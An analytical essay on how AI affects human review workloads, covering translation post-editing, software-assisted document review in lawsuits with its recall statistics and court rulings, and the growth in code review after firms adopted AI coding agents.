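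Working in a rare language protects translators less than it used to. At a strategy meeting in January 2026, CIOL concluded that AI had improved faster than expected over the past year, including in Arabic and Chinese. It has long said that AI performs poorly in non-European languages, but now thinks this is probably out of date for a growing number of them.

Creative translation seems to be doing better. Bowker and Rodrigues note that the 2026 edition of the European survey recorded an upturn in business in entertainment, arts and culture. According to Peng, no established publisher in China prints raw machine translations. But publishers can still replace translators with post-editors. Slator's *Should Linguists Be Credited for Book Post-Editing* reports that post-editors of machine-translated books in Denmark were being credited as translators and collecting the payments that authors and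 translators receive for library loans. The Danish translators' and authors' associations declared in April 2025 that such editing should not count as translation. If official statistics count it anyway, they will include people who mostly check machine output among working literary translators.

European institutions are still hiring. The Irish Times' *‘The focus is finding people from Ireland’* (2026) reports that in October the EU was looking for new English translators, and the European Parliament held a recruitment event in Dublin. Since Britain left the EU, Ireland has been the obvious place to find them, but Ireland has the lowest proportion of secondary school students studying two or more foreign languages. The campaign may therefore reflect a shortage of candidates more than an increase in pages to translate.

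## Did software shrink document review in lawsuits?

Document review software identifies emails that nobody needs to read, whereas machine translation gives people more drafts to check. American courts have accepted the use of this software since 2012. It clearly reduces the reading in a given case, but it is much harder to tell whether document review as a whole needs fewer people.

### Why reading became the largest cost

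Discovery is meant to narrow a dispute and prevent surprises at trial. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) explains that the rules for answering a request create competing pressures. One federal rule treats an incomplete answer as a failure to answer, while another says judges must limit discovery if its burden outweighs its likely benefit.

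Email made this balance harder to achieve. In *Law in the Age of Exabytes*, Baron (2011) described rapid growth in the electronic material at issue in civil lawsuits. In *Where the Money Goes* (2012), the research organisation RAND examined the cost of producing such material in 57 cases at eight very large companies. Review typically accounted for about 73% of the cost, processing the files for 19% and collecting them for 8%. The companies chose the cases themselves, so the figures may not hold for lawsuits in general.

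RAND saw little room to make reading cheaper. The highest speed anyone claimed for unaided reviewers was about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. In that time, a trained speed reader can skim about 600 words and understand half of them. Companies had already replaced some law-firm staff with contract lawyers, who work on temporary projects for lower pay, and RAND thought their rates might not fall any further. The remaining way to save money was to read a smaller share of the documents.

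Lawyers already used search terms to find relevant documents, but not very well. In a 1985 experiment that Grossman and Cormack recount, paralegals searched a collection until they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%.

### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review (TAR) replaces the search terms with examples. *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review* (Guruli, 2026) describes two main versions. In the older one, lawyers who know the case label a sample of documents as relevant or not, and the software learns from those labels to classify the rest. In the newer one, the software ranks the documents, reviewers read those at the top, and the software keeps re-ranking the rest based on their decisions.

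As reviewers work down the ranking, they find fewer relevant documents, and at some point they stop. They then run what lawyers call an elusion test, reading a random sample of the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones eluded the search.

Suppose a company has 500,000 documents. Reviewers read the 50,000 that the software ranks highest and mark 16,000 as relevant. They then read 2,250 of the other 450,000 at random and find 20 relevant ones, or 0.89%. That suggests the 450,000 contain about 4,000 relevant documents. Estimated recall, the share of all relevant documents that they found, is 16,000 out of 20,000, or 80%. They have read 52,250 documents, just over a tenth of the collection. At 50 an hour, that takes 1,045 hours, instead of 10,000 for the whole collection.

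The review missed a fifth of the relevant documents, even though its elusion rate was only 0.89%. That rate would have been only 4% if the reviewers had found nothing. Because the estimate comes from a sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere between about 72% and 87%.

A more serious weakness is that the test covers only the unread pile. If the reviewers had also read and wrongly rejected 5,000 relevant documents, true recall would be 16,000 out of 25,000, or 64%, but the test would still give 80%.

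### Is a human reader the right standard?

Studies of human reviewers gave lawyers reasons to doubt an assumption many of them held, that reading every document was the most accurate method and software could at best come close. In *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, Barnett and Godjevac analysed a trial in which a company gave the same 28,209 documents to seven teams of lawyers, five from review companies and two from law firms. The teams judged each email and its attachments as a group. All seven agreed on only 43% of the groups, calling 9% relevant and 34% irrelevant. The strictest team marked 23% as relevant and the most generous 54%.

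Of the groups that at least one team considered relevant, all seven teams agreed on only 13%. Requiring all seven to agree is a strict test, and any two of them agreed more often. Barnett and Godjevac also worked for a company that sold review software. Still, the client couldn't pick the best supplier as it had hoped, because it trusted neither law firm's answers enough to grade the others against them.

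In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had new reviewers and two software companies reclassify documents from a finished merger investigation. The new reviewers and the software each found only about half of the documents that the original lawyers had marked as relevant.

Grossman and Cormack then argued that software-assisted review could be better than reading everything. They used data from a 2009 research competition in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. The organisers wrote mock requests for documents, and a senior lawyer decided what counted as relevant to each. Law students and professional reviewers labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. The competing teams could appeal against those labels to the senior lawyer, whose decision was final.

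Grossman and Cormack compared these reviewers with two of the teams, the company H5 and the University of Waterloo, on five requests. Average recall was 77% for the teams and 59% for the reviewers, but this difference could have been due to chance. Precision, the share of selected documents that were relevant, was 85% for the teams and 32% for the reviewers, a difference too large to attribute to chance. People on the two teams had read an average of only 1.9% of the collection.

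Most of the reviewers' errors were clear-cut. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed and judged only 4% of them debatable. One request was for anything about destroying documents, but a reviewer marked an email as irrelevant even though its writer planned to be shredding until 11 a.m.

Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Against the Machines*, argued that Grossman and Cormack's comparison was tilted towards the software. Grossman and Cormack had picked the two of eleven teams that seemed most likely to beat human review, and Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry. Average recall across all 24 entries was 41%, below the human reviewers' 59%, although the 41% covers two requests that the 59% leaves out. The teams won about 90% of their appeals, while the human reviewers had no chance to defend their decisions. Some of those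 reviewers were student volunteers, who may have been less careful than lawyers on a real case.

The most important objection is that someone at Waterloo read every document before the team submitted it, so part of the high precision came from human checking. The study therefore compares two ways of using reviewers and can't show how well the software would have done without them.

These objections weaken the claim that software is more accurate than people, but they matter less for how many hours review takes. Bill Dimm, one of the critics whom Keeling and colleagues quote, accepted that software-assisted review costs much less. Waterloo's team spent about 30 hours on each request. But Keeling and colleagues also point out that hardly anyone reads a whole collection, because lawyers narrow it with search terms first. The fifty-fold saving Grossman and Cormack calculated is therefore much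 larger than most clients would have seen.

### What judges accepted in 2012

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the federal magistrate judge Andrew Peck called computer-assisted review "an acceptable way to search for relevant ESI [electronically stored information] in appropriate cases". This was the first time a court had formally approved the method. According to Keeling and colleagues, Peck did not order lawyers to use the software, though some enthusiasts reported that he had. Irish and English courts later approved the method too. ACC Docket's *Advanced Text Analytics Tools Gain Acceptance, Use in the Legal E-discovery Process* reports that the English judge thought a senior lawyer's judgement, applied by software, could be more consistent than that of dozens of separate reviewers.

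Courts still hold lawyers responsible for the result. Under federal rule 26(g), a lawyer must sign each response and certify that it follows a reasonable inquiry. The rule has never required anyone to read every document, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* explains. A lawyer who relies on software must be able to defend how the team trained it and tested the result. The side that hands over the documents normally chooses the method, and an opponent who objects must point to a specific gap.

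### Language models as first readers

Large language models need no labelled examples. A lawyer describes in ordinary language what counts as relevant, and the model judges each document and gives its reasons. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, reports a test of Relativity's aiR for Review on 1,600 documents from a finished case. The tool achieved 89% recall and 85% precision but had mixed results sorting documents by legal issue.

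In June 2026 Robert Keeling, who had defended human review in 2020, published a larger comparison with colleagues at the law firm Redgrave, using 45,004 documents from lawsuits over opioid painkillers. In one review, a lawyer wrote instructions for the language model aiR and accepted its decisions. In the other, older TAR software selected documents for 24 contract lawyers, who made the final decisions. The comparison scored both reviews against an expert's labels on a random sample of 1,000 documents. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that aiR found 88% of the relevant documents and the contract lawyers found 64%. The aiR review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, and the other review took 1,123 hours.

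The language model had lower precision, at 29% compared with 39%. Keeling explains in *Results Are In*, a post on Relativity's website, that the firm deliberately chose difficult documents. A document counted as relevant only if it showed that someone had followed, broken or recklessly ignored certain drug laws.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and objected that the two reviews had done different tasks. People could reject the older software's choices but not the language model's. Treating both tools alike changes the recall figures:

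| | Language model | Older software |
|---|---|---|
| Software has the final say | 88% | 97% |
| Contract lawyers can reject its choices | 60% | 64% |

The headline comparison was between the 88% in the first row and the 64% in the second. The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the older software had picked out three-quarters of the collection by then. But the table shows that the contract lawyers caused most of the loss, since they rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant. The expert's own judgments were also uncertain. When Keeling's team showed him the model's reasons for 151 documents he had rejected, he changed his mind about ten and called six more borderline, though nobody tested whether those reasons were correct or merely persuasive.

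Cormack and Grossman also tried an older method of their own, which learns from labels on a sample and then classifies everything. With 2,000 documents labelled by the contract lawyers, it did about as well as the language model. Those lawyers reviewed 30 to 40 documents an hour, so the labelling would take them 50 to 65 hours. Most of the saving therefore came from accepting the software's classifications as final, which lawyers could have done years earlier.

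The saving also shrinks if people check documents for privilege before handing them over. At 88% recall and 29% precision, the language model would have selected about 10,000 documents, nearly twice as many as the human team. Reading those at the same pace would take another 250 to 330 hours. Total human time would still be about 70–75% lower, rather than 98% lower, than in the human review.

Whether this saves money depends on the price of the software. Cormack and Grossman asked Relativity what it charges for use beyond a subscription's allowance, but the company declined to say. If contract lawyers cost $40 an hour and the lawyer who instructs the model costs $400 an hour, the language model would be cheaper at any price below about 84 cents per document, not counting privilege checks.

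The same experiment exposed a weakness of the elusion test, the standard quality check, which samples the documents that the software has set aside. According to Cameron, the human team's test reported 100% recall when the true figure was 64%, because the missing documents were among those that people had read and rejected. A random sample of the whole collection revealed the problem.

### How courts and opponents have responded

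As of early 2026, no court had declared it reasonable to let a language model decide relevance, as Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) noted. The first federal decision to accept the practice came on 30 June, according to DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), which Peck, now retired from the bench, co-wrote. In that antitrust case, *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn planned to have aiR make the final decision on 204,444 documents while people checked samples from each category. Reading them all at 50 an hour would have taken about 4,100 hours.

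The customers suing LinkedIn did not object to that plan. They wanted to stop LinkedIn from narrowing the collection with search terms first, to have aiR run on the complete files of all 19 employees concerned, and to see its error estimates. Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three demands. Her decision binds no other court. She also did not have to rule on letting the model make the final decisions, because nobody challenged it.

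The demand for complete files shows how cheaper reading could create more review. If software can read anything for a few cents, an opponent can argue that a wide search is no longer a burden. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that opposing parties and the government sometimes make this argument. Beeler rejected it in this case because the full files would have come to several terabytes, which cost money to store and process whether people or software read them. Another judge could decide differently where the data is cheap to collect.

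Some opponents have negotiated for more information. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, the two sides agreed to share their instructions to the model and their error estimates, according to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026). In December 2025 a British tribunal was more cautious than Beeler. It accepted AI that assists human reviewers under rigorous checks but doubted that language models could handle the complexity of the case.

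### Did review hours fall?

Whether software shrank document review depends on what lawyers did before. The table uses the earlier collection of 500,000 documents and a review speed of 50 documents an hour. It assumes that search terms would select a fifth of the collection and that people checking a language model's work would read 5,000 documents.

| Method | Documents people read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
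| Read everything | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Read what matches search terms | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Rank with TAR, then sample the rest | 52,250 | 1,045 |
| Let a language model decide, check samples | 5,000 | 100 |

TAR cuts review hours by 90% compared with reading everything and by 48% compared with using search terms. Hours would return to the search-term level once the amount of reading grew 1.9-fold, which would take about three years at 25% a year. But data can grow without adding that much reading. Cormack and Grossman point out that the work of reviewing a ranked collection depends mainly on how many relevant documents it contains, so a million extra newsletters add little work. With a language model, volume would have to grow 20-fold before hours returned to the search-term level, not counting any privilege checks.

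Spending figures don't show whether software shrank document review. Guruli still calls review the most expensive part of discovery in 2026, but that could be true even if TAR had greatly reduced its cost. Starting from RAND's figures, review costs could fall by 70% and still exceed processing costs, if the other costs stayed the same. Review would then make up about 45% of the total.

Companies were also slow to adopt the software. At the end of 2011, none of the eight companies RAND studied used software to classify documents for review, although one study suggested it could save 80% of lawyers' hours. ACC Docket, a magazine for companies' in-house lawyers, later complained that analytics had saved little because firms added the software to their old procedures without removing any work.

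### Paralegals and contract reviewers

Bessen's paralegal example is based on national employment figures. While document-search software grew into a billion-dollar business after 2000, the United States added more than 50,000 paralegals and legal-support workers and about 250,000 lawyers. Paralegal and support jobs grew faster than the labour force as a whole.

These figures are weak evidence about document reviewers. Paralegals also prepare filings and organise cases, and contract lawyers, whom official statistics count with all other lawyers, do much of the large-scale reading. Keeling and colleagues cite a 2014 article reporting that the Posse List, a job list, had more than 14,000 contract lawyers looking for work. Some of them would have done other legal work, and some reviewers were not on the list. But if all 14,000 had left the profession, the loss would have equalled less than 6%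 of the growth in lawyers that Bessen reports, so total employment could easily have risen even if document review collapsed.

Another problem is that Bessen's count begins in 2000, twelve years before *Da Silva Moore*. For most of those years, the software mainly helped people search and organise documents that they then read themselves. Meanwhile, companies were moving from paper to email, which gave reviewers more to read. Growth in that period doesn't rule out a later decline, once software began to replace human reading.

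The more direct evidence points to such a decline, but it is thin. The Posse List reported that the need for large numbers of contract lawyers had dwindled as the technology improved, while demand rose for people who understood electronic discovery. This is one job site's impression and isn't backed by a count. RAND suggested in 2012 that pay might have bottomed out, but clients were already looking for cheaper labour then, so the low pay can't be attributed to TAR.

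The newer jobs also need fewer people. Guruli describes teams of legal specialists, workflow managers and data technicians who work alongside reviewers. In Redgrave's test, one lawyer did in 18 hours the work that had taken 24 people an average of 47 hours each. Demand for specialists can grow quickly from a low base without making up for losses on that scale. Document review probably takes fewer total hours than it would have without software, and contract lawyers probably bore most of the loss. We don't know whether the total is lower than in 2000.

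### Why most documents can go unread

An American rule requires a doctor to read every scan, but litigation requires only a reasonable search at a cost that suits the dispute. A review can therefore miss a fifth of the relevant documents and still be lawful. Lawyers could also see from the studies of human reviewers that reading every document would still have missed some relevant ones.

Document review also has a shared measure of error. Both sides in a lawsuit can discuss recall, which is the share of relevant documents that the review found. A few thousand randomly chosen documents are enough to estimate it roughly, as long as the sample includes documents that people rejected. A lawyer who knows the case can read the sample and judge immediately which documents are relevant, whereas a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a scan that looked normal hid a tumour.

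However, recall gives equal weight to every relevant document, even though a single email can decide a case. Keeling and colleagues reported that software could not reliably identify the documents that lawyers later used at depositions and trial. Their data predate today's language models, but a search with 95% recall may still miss the document that decides the case.

Omissions also hurt mainly the other side, because the company searching its files saves money by reading less, while its opponent loses whatever evidence the search misses. Under Beeler's ruling, the opponent can see the error estimates only after identifying a specific gap, which is difficult without knowing what is missing. This imbalance in risk may partly explain why the trade tolerates unread documents.

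Companies have stronger reasons to check what they hand over. Releasing a privileged document harms their own case, and a court may not let them take it back, as Arena's lawyers learned. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) treats human review of AI's privilege decisions as part of a lawyer's duty to supervise. Privilege review grows with the number of documents a company hands over, so software that finds more relevant documents, or selects more irrelevant ones by mistake, gives reviewers more to read.

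## Does AI-written code create more review work?

When programmers use AI, as in translation, a machine writes the draft and people check it. But on most software teams, programmers already checked each other's work before AI, and the systems that store their code record when each review starts and ends. Economists have used these records to follow hundreds of firms as they adopted AI. Their results suggest that AI-written code does create more review work, but much less than the reported increases in review time imply, because most of that time is spent waiting.

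### How a change gets approved

Suppose an online shop wants to accept discount codes. Someone describes the task in an issue tracker, a shared to-do list, and a programmer takes it on. The programmer works on a separate copy of the program, called a branch, and saves progress in commits, small sets of related edits that the team can undo. When the task is done, the programmer submits a pull request, and after reviewers approve it, someone merges the branch into the main program. Occasionally, the team packages the program as a release.

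Automated tests usually run first and catch code that crashes or breaks something the team thought to test. The reviewer looks for other problems. If a change adds discount codes, for example, the reviewer checks what happens when a customer enters two codes or a code worth more than the order, and whether a stranger could guess valid codes. The reviewer also checks whether the change meets the task's requirements and whether a colleague will be able to understand it in a year. These checks require some knowledge of the surrounding program, which limits who can do them.

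A review can last for days but involve very little work. Say the programmer submits the discount change at 10 a.m. on Monday. A colleague opens it at 10 on Tuesday, reads for 20 minutes and asks for a correction. The programmer sends the correction on Wednesday, and the colleague spends 10 minutes on it on Thursday morning before approving it at 10. The system records a review of three days, including one day before anyone looked at the change. Only the reviewer's half hour of work counts as time per item (t) in H = V × s × t.

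### The Harvard study

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) give the fullest account of what happened when firms adopted AI. They used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events, including code changes, finished tasks and calendar entries, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records also show when each firm began using AI coding tools.

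Firms adopted these tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them. Suppose pull requests rise by 40% at a firm that starts using AI in January and by 15% over the same months at a similar firm that waits until autumn. The estimated effect of AI is the difference, 25 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if pull requests would otherwise have grown at the same rate at both firms. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the timing of adoption depended largely on how long each firm spent on security checks, legal approval and pilot projects. A firm that changes how it manages its engineers while adopting AI could still distort the result.

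The study examined assistants and agents separately. Assistants suggest code as a programmer types or answer questions in a chat window, while agents carry out whole tasks semi-independently. After firms adopted assistants, lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all statistically significant.

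Finished work did not keep up. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks that firms marked as resolved in Jira, an issue tracker. Firms do this once the code is in use. Neither kind of tool raised that number significantly, and for agents the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Tasks might have become bigger, which would hide a real gain, so the economists trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The predicted time did not change.

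The paper's abstract attributes the gap between the extra code and the finished work to code review. The detailed figures appear in Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, which reports that the average review took 49% longer after firms adopted agents and that reviewers left 35% more comments on each pull request.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November, with data up to August 2026. The programmer Chris Woodruff summarised the new results in a newsletter, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). The table compares the effects of agents reported in the two versions, and the November figures come from that newsletter.

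| After adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms studied | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Time in review | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |
| Finished tasks | no significant change | +14%, borderline |

The new estimate for finished tasks is higher than the 12% ceiling in the August version. Better agents may explain the increase, since the new data include five more months of their use. But the set of firms also changed, so the two columns don't reliably show a trend. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code.

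### Longer waits and longer hours

In the November version, the time before a reviewer picks up a change rose by 60%, and the time from pickup to approval rose by 59%. Woodruff calls the second period "active review", but it can't consist mainly of people reading code. If 36% more pull requests each took 59% more of a reviewer's working time, total review hours would have risen by about 115%. Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by only 43%.

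Dividing the growth in review labour by the growth in pull requests suggests that each pull request took only about 6% more work to review. The comparison is rough because the labour figures are estimated rather than taken from timesheets. But it suggests that most of the extra time between pickup and approval is also waiting time, when the programmer is making corrections or the reviewer is doing something else.

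Delays also make unfinished changes harder to manage. The average number of pull requests open at any moment equals the number submitted per day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. If submissions rise by 36% and each stays open 56% longer, the team has more than twice as many unfinished changes at once. Programmers have to remember what each one was for, and changes that stay open for a long time are more likely to conflict with newer ones.

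One junior engineer told the economists about a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that person looked at the junior's work about once a week. A change that takes 20 minutes to check could wait for days, even if the senior engineer spent no extra time on review.

Chen and Stratton also estimate that coding labour fell by 23%. If the hours saved on coding equalled the hours added to review, review grew from about a third of the combined hours to about half. If review had taken only a fifth of the combined hours before AI, the total would have fallen by nearly 10%. Either way, people at these firms spent more time reviewing each other's changes and less time writing their own.

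The 43% figure probably leaves out some review work. A programmer who gives a task to an agent has to read the result before submitting it, but the records count that time as coding because no pull request exists yet. The time programmers spend deciding whether to accept each suggestion from an assistant is also counted as coding.

In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a sizeable loss of engineering jobs remains possible.

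### More changes, or worse ones?

Reviews could take longer because reviewers have more changes to check or because each change has more problems. Chen and Stratton's model allows for both, since AI increases the number of drafts programmers produce and can also change the quality of those drafts. In the model, the firm can finish only as much software as its reviewers approve.

A hypothetical team has 30 hours a week for review. A good draft takes one hour to review and a bad one takes three, because the reviewer has to explain the problem and check the correction. If 13% of drafts are bad, the average is 1.26 hours and the team can approve about 24 changes a week. Once reviewers are fully busy, extra drafts of the same quality only lengthen the queue. If the share of bad drafts rises to 25%, the average becomes 1.5 hours and the team can approve only 20 changes a week. To approve 10% more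 changes than it did at first, it would then need about 39 hours a week, 31% more than it has.

Pipeline Mag reports that in the August version of the study, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25% after programmers started using agents. For every 100 pull requests before agents, 87 passed without a request for changes. Afterwards there were 123, of which about 92 passed. The number of pull requests therefore rose 23%, but the number acceptable as submitted rose only 6%, which is consistent with the small change in finished work. Programmers usually correct the rest and resubmit them, so most are only delayed.

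Stricter reviewing may be contributing to the bottleneck, so Pipeline Mag goes too far in attributing it to the poor quality of drafts rather than their number. The same junior engineer said the company began requiring a senior colleague to approve AI-generated code after such code caused outages. A rule like that would lengthen reviews even if the code had improved. The extra work could end once managers trusted the agents enough to relax the rule, whereas poor drafts would continue to need repair.

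Evidence on bugs is also ambiguous. Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version of the study that covered 500 companies, said code quality did not seem to be suffering. The November version also found no significant change in bug reports per developer, even though pull requests had risen by 36%. The drafts may contain more errors that reviewers then catch, or they may be no worse than before. Bug reports also don't measure how serious a bug is, and the study has no data on outages.

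This result changed Woodruff's mind. Days earlier, Woodruff had argued in the newsletter that when teams get a lot of AI code, most approve it without proper checks. The firms in the study seem to have checked more carefully instead, although Woodruff suspects that companies that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

Larger pull requests would also lengthen reviews, but Chen and Stratton found no significant change in size. Their other estimates agree, since in both versions lines of code grew only about 6% more than the number of pull requests. However, *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 129,134 GitHub projects, found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than those by people alone. Meta's internal data for 2026 also show larger code changes and slower reviews. Firms probably differ in how far they let agents bundle edits together, and an average across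 hundreds of firms can hide those differences.

Pull requests rose by 36% and review labour by 43%, so the extra pull requests probably explain most of the additional review hours. Problems with the drafts, or stricter standards, probably explain more of the delay after a reviewer picks up a change. Sending a change back once might add only ten minutes of work for the reviewer but delay the change by two days, as with the discount codes.

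Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate software output through 2031, according to Woodruff. If review continues at its current speed, output would rise by 58% and then level off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output would rise by 341%, to 2.8 times the level in the slower scenario. These projections depend on how well a model fitted to the past few years describes the next five. If they are right, a firm could gain a lot from faster review, so the pressure on reviewers may become strong.

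That gain could come from better tools, better drafts or more reviewers. Hiring is the slowest of these, because new employees have to learn the code before they add much to a team's capacity. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews.

### From writing code to releasing it

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern among individual programmers. They followed more than 100,000 people on GitHub through three generations of AI: autocomplete, which finishes a line as the programmer types; interactive agents, which edit code alongside the programmer; and autonomous agents, which can complete a task and submit the pull request themselves. They matched each adopter with a similarly active programmer from exactly one year earlier, because a programmer from the same year who seemed not to use AI might have been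 using it privately.

The table shows the change in weekly activity 21–30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds the effects of all three tools together.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% | 2.5 times |
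| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none possible | 1.3 times |

People tend to try a new tool when they are about to start a busy period, which could exaggerate the tool's apparent effect. To test this, Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at programmers who adopted either of two tools that don't use AI. Activity jumped at first with both tools, then fell back to normal for one and stayed 23% higher for the other. The AI effects are much larger than that.

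They are also much larger than those in the Harvard study. One reason is that Chen and Stratton counted everyone at a firm that had adopted AI, including engineers who rarely used it. Another is that Demirer, Musolff and Yang averaged individuals' percentage changes, which gives people who write little code as much weight as people who write a lot. If one programmer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of programmers and by 62% among the most active. The most active produce most of the code, so the amount of code awaiting review grew by less than the percentages in the table.

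To explain why the gains shrink, they fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new human effort. With their estimates, the output of a stage is

Y = (0.75 × X⁻³ + 0.25 × L⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the output of the previous stage, L is the human effort at this one, and all three equal 1 before AI. The exponents follow from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra machine output is a poor replacement for human effort. If X grows without limit and L stays at 1, Y can never exceed about 1.59. However much code a machine writes, the next stage can grow by at most 59% unless people put in more effort or AI takes over part of that stage too.

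For autocomplete, the formula predicts that a 228% increase in lines of code will lead to about 19% more pull requests and 9% more releases. The measured increases were 11% and 10%. The fit is good partly because the economists chose the two parameters to match these data. With the same parameters, the model predicted too few pull requests for agents, because agents also do some of the work at later stages. The human bottleneck therefore seems to move to later stages as AI improves.

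This is weaker evidence about review than about output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang counted submitted pull requests but did not measure the time spent reading them. Releases can lag for many other reasons, such as a monthly release schedule, and each release may contain more than it used to. Some programmers in the sample contribute only occasionally, and some of their changes may get no review. The economists also found that new apps appeared faster in major app stores, but total use of new apps did not grow. If users don't want more software, faster review would not remove every limit on useful output.

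### Who does the extra review in open-source projects?

In open-source projects, anyone can propose a change, but a few core contributors, often volunteers, decide what goes in. AI makes proposals easier for everyone to write. Scientific American reports that some projects have received more poor AI-generated submissions, which take up core contributors' time.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues studied open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. Core contributors reviewed 6.5% more code, while their productivity in writing original code fell by 19%.

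Core contributors' 6.5% increase in reviewing is too small to explain the 19% fall in the code they wrote, unless each review also took much longer. Suppose a core contributor used to spend ten hours a week on new code and five on review. At the same speed, writing less code would free about two hours, while the extra reviewing would take only about 20 minutes. Core contributors may have spent some of the remaining time repairing other people's code. They may also have spent less time on the project.

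In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) found that reviews became faster after agents arrived, the opposite of the Harvard result. The study covered 669 developers in 103 projects, and their reviews also became less detailed and more permissive. The same changes occurred among 228 developers in projects with no visible agent activity, so Awan attributes them to a wider trend rather than agents. However, if people in the comparison projects were using AI without disclosing it, the comparison would hide some of its effect. Agents did seem to improve the information reviewers received, because developers wrote 77% longer descriptions of their changes and tested them somewhat more.

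Review slowed down at firms but not in these projects, possibly because employers can assign staff to review, whereas no one can require volunteers to spend more hours on it. A core contributor who receives twice as many proposals can keep review hours flat by reading each one faster or ignoring some, which reduces scrutiny.

### Why vendors' figures are weaker evidence

The most widely repeated number on this subject comes from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. *The Review Bottleneck*, a blog post, repeats it without naming Faros: programmers who use AI merge 98% more pull requests, but review time has risen by 91%. The 91% figure probably measures how long pull requests stay open, though readers often take it to mean that reviewers work almost twice as much.

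A few long delays can greatly raise such an average. Suppose nine pull requests take five hours each from submission to approval and a tenth takes 100 hours, for an average of 14.5 hours. If the tenth instead takes 240 hours because its reviewer is on holiday, the average nearly doubles to 28.5 hours, although nobody has done any more reviewing.

It is also hard to tell from figures like these whether AI caused the increase. Teams that use a lot of AI may tend to have ambitious deadlines and fast-growing programs, so their review queues might have lengthened anyway. Vendors' customers aren't typical of all software teams, and a company that sells a product to speed up review benefits from showing that review is slow. Chen and Stratton also used data from a vendor, Jellyfish, but they compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not yet done so, and Jellyfish checked the manuscript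 only for confidential information.

Other industry sources also report increases. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* draws on data from more than 400 companies between April and June 2026. Programmers reported the share of AI-written code themselves, while the size of pull requests comes from records, so the finding on size is more reliable. At a company that told its engineers to double their output, the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled.

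*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey. Half of respondents said that each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests than before adopting AI, which is close to the Harvard estimates. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as those written by people, so some of the additional reviewing may be less thorough than one would expect from the hours spent on it.

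## What do software teams do when reviewers cannot keep up?

Suppose a software team receives changes that need 60 hours of review a week, but its reviewers have only 40 hours. If the extra changes wait, the backlog grows by 20 hours every week, so waiting works only for a temporary rush. To keep up, the team could add 50% more reviewing hours, spend a third less time on each change, accept a third fewer changes, or let a third of the changes through without human review, perhaps after a check by AI. In the formula H = V × s × t, spending less time on each change lowers t, accepting fewer changes lowers V, and skipping human review lowers s.

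### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses and tried several of these options at once. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year, and the company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

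The company reached its target in April 2026. Active developers submitted an average of 44 pull requests each that month, up from 21 a month in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-written. More people were also submitting code, so total volume was 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

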